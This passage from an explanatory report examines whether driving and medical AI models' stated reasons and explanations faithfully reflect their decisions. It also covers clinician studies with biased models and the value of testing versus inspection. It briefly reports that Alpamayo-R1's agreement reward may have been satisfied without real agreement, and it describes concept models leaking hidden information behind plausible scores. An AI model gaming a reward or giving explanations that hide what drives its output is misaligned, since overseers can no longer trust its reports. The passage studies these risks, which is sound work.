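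$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_0)-D(a_{\text{reworded}},a_0)$$

Here $a_0$ is the path planned with the original reason, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and rewording moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
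|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. The written reason can evidently influence its path, since changing the written decision moved the path by 0.639 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But deleting the reason left the path almost unchanged.

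Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, since a car without cameras should drive very differently. It may even be safer for the written reason to have little effect on the path, because a mistaken reason could otherwise steer the car into a truck. But the reason explains the path only to the extent that the path depends on it.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by training models with and without written reasoning. Planning scores barely changed without the reasoning but fell sharply without the car's own motion and navigation data. As Manalu and colleagues point out, this compares different trained models, so it cannot show whether a given model's path depends on the reasoning it writes.

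### Comparing the plan with the path

NVIDIA's developers made agreement between reasons and actions part of Alpamayo-R1's training. Software converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reason. The model gets a reward of 1 if the two match in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. The developers tested the effect on a small version of the model:

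| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With a reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the developers rewarded only good reasons, an AI grader rated the reasons much higher, but the reasons matched the car's actions less often. Rewarding agreement between the two fixed this and also made the paths more accurate. However, the developers used the agreement score both as a training reward and as the test, so the model may have learned to satisfy the matching rule in ways that a person would not count as agreement.

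Manalu and colleagues used a different rule. They selected scenes in which the written reason included a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-R1's matched in only 59 of 121 and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers say the released version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with rewards. That extra training may have made the path more sensitive to edited reasons, but it did not improve agreement on this test.

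The test may overstate how often the Alpamayo models' reasons contradict their paths. The reasons often describe small nudges around an obstacle. If a car nudges left on a road that curves right, its path still ends on the right, and the rule would count this as a contradiction. Human judges could determine whether the reason and path really disagree by looking at the path relative to the lane.

AutoVLA's results also show that a model's written reasons can match its path even when the path depends only weakly on them. Its stated direction nearly always matched its path, yet changing the decision in its reasons had a fairly small effect. The driving instruction it receives as input could explain this, since an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left.

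*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths. Good answers about a scene therefore do not guarantee good driving in it, though with so few models the study could have missed a modest relationship between the two.

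### The case for written reasons

Anyone can check written reasons against the scene, which gives them a practical advantage over activations. If the reason given for a car's action is a green light and the light is red, something is wrong. An engineer can search millions of recorded reasons for such errors without knowing anything about the model's layers.

Driving models' written reasons also appear to depend on what the cameras record. In about 400 cases, Manalu and colleagues erased objects cited in the reasons, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran three of the models again. None of the new reasons treated the missing object as present, though the new path did not always match the new reason. Erasing objects that the reasons did not cite would be a useful control, since the reasons should then stay the same.

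Training a model to write reasons may also improve its driving. In difficult recorded scenes, Alpamayo-R1's path error was 12% lower than that of a version trained to output only a path. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the path-only version. These results are a good argument for training with reasons, but they do not show that a particular reason explains a particular path.

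The tests needed depend on what someone wants to use the reasons for:

| Claim about the reasons | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| They describe the scene correctly | They change when the cited object disappears, but not when an uncited one does |
| They affect the answer or path | The output follows edits to the meaning much more than rewording |
| They match what the car does | Independent judges find agreement, using a rule that played no part in training |
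| They include the causes that matter | They mention a planted cue that is known to change the answer |

The last claim matters most for finding shortcuts and is the hardest to support. Bhowal and colleagues describe an earlier chest X-ray study that added cues, such as a fake radiologist's opinion, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. Researchers could do the same with the hospital tags they have planted in other experiments. If a model used the tag but wrote only an accurate description of the lungs, a radiologist could check every sentence against the X-ray without finding the problem.

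## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An accurate explanation of a model can still be useless to the person reading it, and people can be persuaded by inaccurate ones. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in medicine* that even accurate and relevant information explains nothing if the user cannot understand it, and that clinicians have little time to try. Faithfulness tests, which check whether an explanation matches the model, don't involve users, so researchers also have to give people the explanations and record what they decide.

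### What to measure

Four outcomes matter most:

- **Accuracy with the AI.** The fairest comparison is with people who see the AI's answer but no explanation. A comparison with unaided people gives the explanation credit for the prediction.
- **Rejection of wrong advice.** People who follow a model when it is wrong are relying on it too much.
- **Time.** Räz and colleagues describe software that marks a blocked artery in a stroke patient's brain. It saves the radiologist no time, because she still has to check the smaller vessels herself.
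- **Trust that tracks reliability.** People should follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Average accuracy can hide a fall in the rejection of wrong advice:

$$A=p\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $A$ is the person's overall accuracy, $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the person's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In an invented example, doctors who see only the AI's answers are right in 92% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With a persuasive explanation added, these figures become 97% and 10%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctors' accuracy rises from 86.8% to 88.3%, so the explanation looks helpful. But at a hospital where the AI is right only 70% of the time, the same explanation lowers their accuracy from 76.4%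 to 70.9%.

Many studies instead ask clinicians whether they trust or like an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 22 that measured perceived usefulness, 20 had positive results. Only six tested directly whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

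The review describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. People can therefore rate an explanation highly even when they have misread it, and greater trust is harmful when the model is wrong.

### A deliberately biased model

The largest of these experiments tested whether explanations keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, led the study, published in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

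Each participant assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the models' predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

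| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points (before rounding; 95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even with a gain of 7.2 points, much of the harm would have remained.

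These heatmaps showed clinicians a reason to doubt the model, but many apparently missed it or did not know what it meant. Jabbour says this is because clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Training might help, though the experiment did not test it. The participants were judging written cases, and they might be more careful with real patients.

### Explanations that no model produced

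In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions ran a randomised study with 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. To compare types of explanation, the study showed some physicians boxes around the important regions and others a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

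Three radiologists, not an AI, made the explanations to resemble the output of a good system, so the explanations were plausible by design but could not be faithful to any model.

| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

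Boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct, and physicians considered the advice more quickly. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the groups was not significant, but the study had few such cases. With the study's mix of correct and wrong advice, the formula above gives an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. Yet physicians in both groups were wrong in about three quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong. Because the cases with wrong advice were chosen at random, the advice probably caused most of the difference in accuracy between those cases and the ones with correct advice.

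The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice, which they call "simple trust". Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. This could just mean that boxes made correct advice easier to check, but it also means that physicians reached the wrong answer faster when the advice was wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the differences in accuracy and speed.

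The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than an answer alone. It does show that explanations with no connection to a model's reasoning can affect medical decisions.

### Neurosurgeons and faithful heatmaps

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods and chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to their network. They then asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The doctors graded each scan first without help, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing the heatmap.

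Doctors' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The AI alone was right on 88% of the scans, so doctors could have done about as well by always copying it.

The study's counts of individual decisions also show how well the doctors resisted the AI's mistakes:

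| Doctors' correct answers | Alone | With prediction | With heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

Seeing the prediction led doctors to abandon eight correct answers, and the heatmaps helped them recover a net of one. Jin and colleagues suggest the heatmaps failed because they did not describe the clinical features that could help doctors recognise a wrong prediction. A neurosurgeon can usually see where the tumour is, and marking it does not explain why the network classified it as aggressive.

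Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decision changes prompted by heatmaps were wrong, but this was four of 13 changes, among 759 decisions. After seeing the prediction alone, doctors made 44 changes, and eight (18%) were wrong. These numbers are too small to show that heatmaps mislead doctors more than predictions alone do. The design may also understate the value of heatmaps, because doctors had already committed to an answer twice before seeing one.

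Trust followed a different pattern from accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, it rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when the doctors saw the AI's test results, before they had seen any heatmaps. After all 25 scans, it was 6.6.

### How much the 2026 review adds

The review by Ud Din and colleagues found positive results in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly, but this count partly reflects whether AI helps, rather than whether explanations do. For example, the review counts the neurosurgeon study as positive, citing the rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction.

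The studies are also small. Of the 51, 33 had ten or fewer participants, and the largest had 118. The Michigan and Johns Hopkins studies, which the review does not include, had 457 and 220. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts look more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence for examples is the study with 118 participants, which compared heatmaps with counterfactual images (scans altered to flip the model's answer). Participants understood and trusted the counterfactuals more, but they were not medical experts, and the results do not show that they made better diagnoses. In a separate study of 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the system showed similar past cases.

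In one study of prostate MRI, heatmaps did not help ten radiologists find lesions. In another, concept-based explanations improved seven radiologists' scoring of lesions. The studies differed in more than the type of explanation, so the comparison at most suggests that concepts help more than heatmaps. In a larger test at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged concept-based explanations of pregnancy scans useful in about three quarters of cases, but this is again a rating, not a measure of their decisions.

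More explanation can also make decisions worse. The review describes a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians became less accurate as the system gave them more detail. In another study, concept scores and typical examples raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

### Where explanations have helped

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of lesion, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave detailed explanations in the terms dermatologists use than with a standard AI. That is roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 36 images, a small gain but worthwhile if it holds in clinics. Both conditions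 included AI, so this was the right comparison for testing the explanations. An earlier study by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), reported gains in trust and confidence, which are weaker evidence of benefit.

Written explanations produced a larger gain in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, by then an old model:

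| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the top one |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

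Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often in both groups (last column), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps, which may explain some of the gain, but the advantage remained significant after adjusting for this. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, though this excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

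In the larger experiment, the list of five diagnoses was associated with the most overreliance on the top answer. This is surprising because doctors are taught to consider alternatives, and Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of ten clinicians in which arguments for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy.

Testing false explanations would also help separate the effect of an explanation's content from its persuasive effect. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which researchers secretly gave clinicians false explanations, made by shuffling which factors supposedly contributed to the recommended insulin dose. If false explanations improve decisions as much as real ones, the improvement does not come from the content.

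### Drivers and engineers

These medical results do not transfer easily to driving. The physicians who saw boxes spent about 19 seconds on each piece of advice, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 285 metres in that time. An experiment with drivers would have to measure how often they take over when the car is about to make a mistake, how often they do so needlessly, and how long they take. An experiment with remote operators would have to measure whether they give the car the right instruction and how quickly. Passengers usually cannot intervene, so explanations for them may reasonably aim at comfort, but their comfort is not evidence that the car is safe.

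Engineers debugging a model have more time than doctors and can act on information that is of little use to a doctor in an emergency. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. An engineer who learns this can remove the variable and retrain the model.

For this audience, the outcomes to measure are the number of faults found, the time taken, and whether the repaired model works better on new data. The test with dog photographs described earlier comes closest to measuring the number of faults found, since about half of its participants had trained a model. The experiments on removing shortcuts tested the repaired networks, but they did not compare engineers who had explanations with those who had only test results, so they cannot show how much the explanations helped find the faults.

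## Is thorough testing enough without looking inside?

Some philosophers and medical researchers think thorough testing is enough, without an explanation of how the network works, as long as the testing is more demanding than usual. Developers would test a network on patients from several hospitals, compare it with current practice in a trial, and state the one use they had tested it for. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

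### The case for relying on tests

Medicine accepts some treatments before anyone can explain how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. A plausible account of how a network works could mislead a hospital in the same way.

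*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and recommends rigorous validation instead. But Ghassemi does not reject explanations altogether. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks, recommends using them to audit systems for flaws and biases. The objection therefore applies mainly to explanations shown to doctors, and engineers can still look inside the systems.

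Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a doctor may believe an opaque system, which they call computational reliabilism. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
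- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that when a second algorithm explains the first, for example by drawing a heatmap, users need a reason to trust the second algorithm too. This is a good argument against taking heatmaps at face value. But their own theory suggests that users could also trust an interpretability method because of its record, such as how well it exposes shortcuts that researchers have planted. Current methods have a mixed record, though better methods could improve on it.

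Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, two doctors may both accept the prediction but act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### Why a network is not like aspirin

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm can also become unreliable because the world changes. In their example, an algorithm correctly treats doubtful scans from one postcode as signs of serious cancer, because a toxic factory operates there. After the factory closes, the algorithm overdiagnoses people from that postcode, and some have unnecessary surgery. They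 say only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, which is an argument for more testing. But an engineer who knew that the algorithm used the postcode could have rechecked it when the factory closed.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. Explanations could help developers discard clinically implausible models before a trial. For images, though, they concede much of Ghassemi's point. A doctor knows what it means for a model to rely on a patient's glucose level, but a highlighted patch of pixels does not show what the network recognised.

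A pneumonia study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues is one of the best examples of why testing alone is not enough. Models trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved lives. More test data from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used such a model to decide who could go home might have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

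Defenders of testing can rightly answer that the model correctly predicted who would die under current care, and that nobody should use it for a different decision without a new test. But someone first has to notice that the decision is different from what the model was tested on. Inspecting what a model had learned revealed the problem without putting patients at risk, whereas in a trial, patients might have died before anyone found it.

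### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a network detects 300 collapsed lungs in a row, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If only one patient in 1,000 has a collapsed lung, developers would need scans of about 300,000 patients to find 300 cases.

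For cars, a natural comparison is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death, or 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 578 million if there are two.

In September 2026, Waymo reported that its taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Waymo says the fleet has been driving over 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million within two more weeks. At least the largest fleet can now cover that distance. However, Waymo's announcement does not give a separate count of deaths, so it does not show that there were none in those miles. The 1.09 figure also covers all American roads, not just the areas where Waymo operates.

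The formula assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions. If a good record in Phoenix is not evidence about Atlanta, each city needs its own 275 million miles. The table uses Waymo's mileage up to March 2026 and shows the upper limit that would follow if nobody had died:

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles, assuming none so far |
|---|---|---|
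| Phoenix | 80.6 million | 3.7 |
| San Francisco | 67.1 million | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 5.8 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 56 |
| All five together | 220.6 million | 1.4 |

Even a perfect record in Austin would not rule out a death rate 17 times the human figure. There is some evidence that crash rates differ between cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to that result. The cars also change. In July 2026, Waymo was testing its system in a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

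Less severe outcomes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Up to March 2026, Waymo counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers. The difference was 47 crashes, which implies about three instead of 50. Allowing for chance, the expected number for Waymo is probably below eight, still far fewer than 50. If Waymo's human benchmark is sound, this is strong evidence of safety that didn't require explaining a network.

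But companies can collect this kind of evidence only after their cars are on the road. Waymo calls it "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to judge whether its system is ready. A hospital or carmaker about to use a new system has no such record yet.

### When patients, scanners or streets change

A shorter test could concentrate on dangerous situations, but choosing them is difficult. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that engineers would have to drive an impractical number of hours to meet rare, critical scenes by chance. Adding staged scenes makes the test set unrepresentative of ordinary driving, so its error rate may not predict the error rate on the road. Engineers may also choose the wrong scenes, because a scene that looks ordinary to a person can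 have unusual pixel values. Willers and colleagues suggest training another network to represent the driving data compactly, then using that representation to guide testing towards examples that the engineers missed.

Conditions also change after the test. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of ageing sensors and electric scooters. Many training datasets contain no scooters, so a detector trained on one would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A planner that predicts walking speed for pedestrians could then miscalculate when the scooter will reach a crossing.

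A network can start relying on different evidence even if its weights stay fixed. Suppose a network that detects collapsed lungs uses both the edge of the lung and the chest drain. If a hospital's new scanner blurs the edge, the drain will influence the network's answers more. Average accuracy might hardly fall if most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, but those without one would be at greater risk of a missed diagnosis.

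Repeated testing can detect such changes, but it needs recent images with reliable diagnoses. Monitoring the network's activations needs no diagnoses and could give an earlier warning when new images produce different activations. It would also produce false alarms, because activations can change without making the answers worse.

### Models that people can read

Rudin recommends avoiding opaque models for high-stakes decisions. As Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) report in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, she argues that explanations made after training must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against a probe or an intervention, which measures one property and is not meant to replace the model.

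The main worry about readable models is that they may be less accurate. Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model that predicted whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour:

| Model | Usually considered readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | No | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | Yes | 0.827 |
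| Support vector machine | No | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.784 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | No | 0.748 |

The convolutional network would rank a random pair of patients, one ready and one not, in the wrong order 7.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for logistic regression. Giving up that much accuracy could harm patients. But opaque models are not always more accurate. Logistic regression scored higher than three of the four opaque models, though it beat the support vector machine by only 0.001. The comparison also left out some readable designs, such as models that add up a separate curve for each measurement.

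Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that was as accurate as the best machine learning method and as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. The model uses clinical records, in which each input has a meaning. A weighted sum of a million pixels would also be simple, but people couldn't read it because individual pixels don't have that kind of meaning.

For images, developers can instead build a concept model, which first scores named concepts and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. The scores may not fully explain the diagnosis, because they can carry information about things other than the named concepts, a problem called leakage. In an invented example, a model scores "visible lung edge" at 0.91 when the edge is clear and there is no drain, and at 0.95 when there is also a drain. If it diagnoses a collapsed lung only above 0.93, the drain determines the diagnosis.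 The doctor sees a high score for the lung edge in both cases and has no reason to suspect the drain. Training can produce such a model because it rewards correct diagnoses, and small shifts in the scores help the model make them.

Rounding every score to yes or no would close this channel. It would also discard useful differences of degree, such as how much fluid surrounds a lung, so a loss of accuracy after rounding would not prove that the scores had been leaking information. Developers can test for leakage more directly by adding a drain to an X-ray and checking whether the score for the lung edge changes. Even a model designed to be readable therefore needs such interventions to show that its concepts are labeled correctly.

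### Where explanations fit in a safety case

Jia and colleagues chose the convolutional network for their ventilator study and wrote part of a safety case for it. The overall claim was that the network predicts in time when a patient is ready to breathe without the ventilator. To support it, they called for evidence about the data, the choice of model, the training, the software and the model's performance. Explanations contributed at three points:

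| Question | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Should the training data include patients who had to go back on the ventilator within 48 hours? | Estimate how much each training patient affected one prediction | Several of these patients made the prediction worse, so the researchers left the whole group out |
| Does the network rely on medically sensible information? | Rank the inputs by their average importance | Sedation, oxygen and ventilator settings mattered most, while age, gender and ethnicity mattered little |
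| Do small changes flip the answer? | Search for changes that would reverse one patient's prediction | Each example that the search found changed at least five inputs |

This evidence is uneven. The first finding rests mainly on one case where two versions of the network disagreed. Comparing both on many new patients would have been a more direct way to choose between them. The ranking agreed with clinicians' expectations, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. The search in the last row covered only one patient, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is not enough, and did not rule out a smaller change that would also flip the answer.

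The last method is also close to ordinary testing, since it changes inputs and observes how the output responds. Often the choice is which tests to run, and some of them use information from inside the network.

Jia and colleagues do not claim that explanations are enough. They say that their evidence would not justify using the network on patients and that clinical trials will often be necessary. For images, they suggest that concept methods such as TCAV may be more useful than heatmaps.

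Neuron coverage borrows an idea from software testing. Programmers check that their tests run every branch of a program at least once. Similarly, people testing a neural network try to activate as many of its units as possible. Researchers dispute whether this is a good criterion. A unit can respond to several unrelated things, so activating it once does not test everything it does.

### Would the same money find more faults through testing?

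Almost everyone in this debate accepts that hospitals and carmakers should test their systems. They disagree mainly about whether measurements inside a network predict failures that an equally expensive test would miss. If inspection finds only what the same money spent on test images would have found, it adds little to a safety case.

Whether thorough testing is enough probably depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a developer can afford 5,000 more labelled scans, chosen at random. If a fault affects one patient in 100, about 50 of these scans will come from affected patients, and the test will probably expose the fault if the developer compares results across subgroups. If it affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that the scans include no affected patients is 61%. The developer would need about 500,000 random scans to include 50 affected patients.

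If inspection suggests a possible fault, the developer can collect 50 scans to test for it. Even if only one suggestion in 20 is correct, checking all 20 would take 1,000 scans rather than 500,000. Inspection could therefore be worthwhile despite many false leads, but only if the real fault is among the suggestions and the relevant scans are not too hard to find.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the COVID-19 study described earlier, DeGrave and colleagues found that the network failed on images from another hospital system. They then used explanations to identify possible causes that few people would have thought to test, such as the position of the shoulders. But they did not compare this with putting the same effort into more tests. In the experiments on removing shortcuts, the internal measurement suggested that the transformers were fixed, but a simple test with edited images showed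 that they were not.

A fair comparison of testing and inspection would give two teams the same networks and the same budget. One team would buy more test data, and the other would look inside the networks and test for the faults it suspects. Both would list the failures they expect before anyone tries the networks at new hospitals or in new cities, and the organisers would then count each team's correct predictions and false alarms. The networks should include faults that arose naturally, because researchers who plant a fault tend to choose one that is easy to name.

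## What do regulators and safety standards accept as evidence?

As of December 2026, regulators of medical devices and cars rely mainly on test results. None of the main rules requires a developer to show what a network represents internally. Some require or recommend transparency to users, such as telling a hospital that the training data included only adults. A few also cover explanations of single outputs, such as heatmaps. Neither these disclosures nor these explanations are evidence about internal representations, such as a measurement of how much a network's diagnoses depend on its concept vector for chest drains.

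### Medical devices in the United States

American law requires a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is either reasonably safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company must also supply labelling that enables people to use the device safely. These duties are binding but not specific to neural networks.

Most of the detail is in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document. FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and it uses "should" for recommendations. In October 2026, FDA made finalising this draft one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

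Much of the draft concerns transparency to users. FDA recommends that the labelling explain what the output means, describe the training and test data, list known limitations, and report accuracy for subgroups such as age, sex, race and type of equipment. Explanations of single outputs are optional. A developer who includes a heatmap should explain it in the labelling and test it, because a display not validated for its users could "significantly mislead" them.

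The draft also calls for a description of the network's architecture, features and parameters that is detailed enough for a specialist to build an equivalent model. These details describe the inside of the network but are not evidence about its representations. Even with a complete list of the weights, a reviewer would not know which concepts the network had learned.

FDA treats shortcuts mainly as a problem of data, as when every melanoma photograph in a set includes a ruler. It recommends test images from clinical sites that were not used in development, suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the country may be appropriate, and asks for separate results by subgroup. It also acknowledges that a shortcut is especially hard to identify when it appears in both the training and the test data. Chest drains are a good example, since hospitals everywhere use them. The recommended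 subgroup analysis can include "other relevant confounding factors", but it would cover drains only if someone thought to include them.

For software that helps doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. This is good evidence about the product as a whole, but to show that a heatmap helps, the developer would also need a group of doctors who see the prediction without the heatmap.

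Explanations have more legal weight for some software that does not read images. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including models that write out their reasons. It asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no requirements, but the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject.

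### The EU AI Act and its dates

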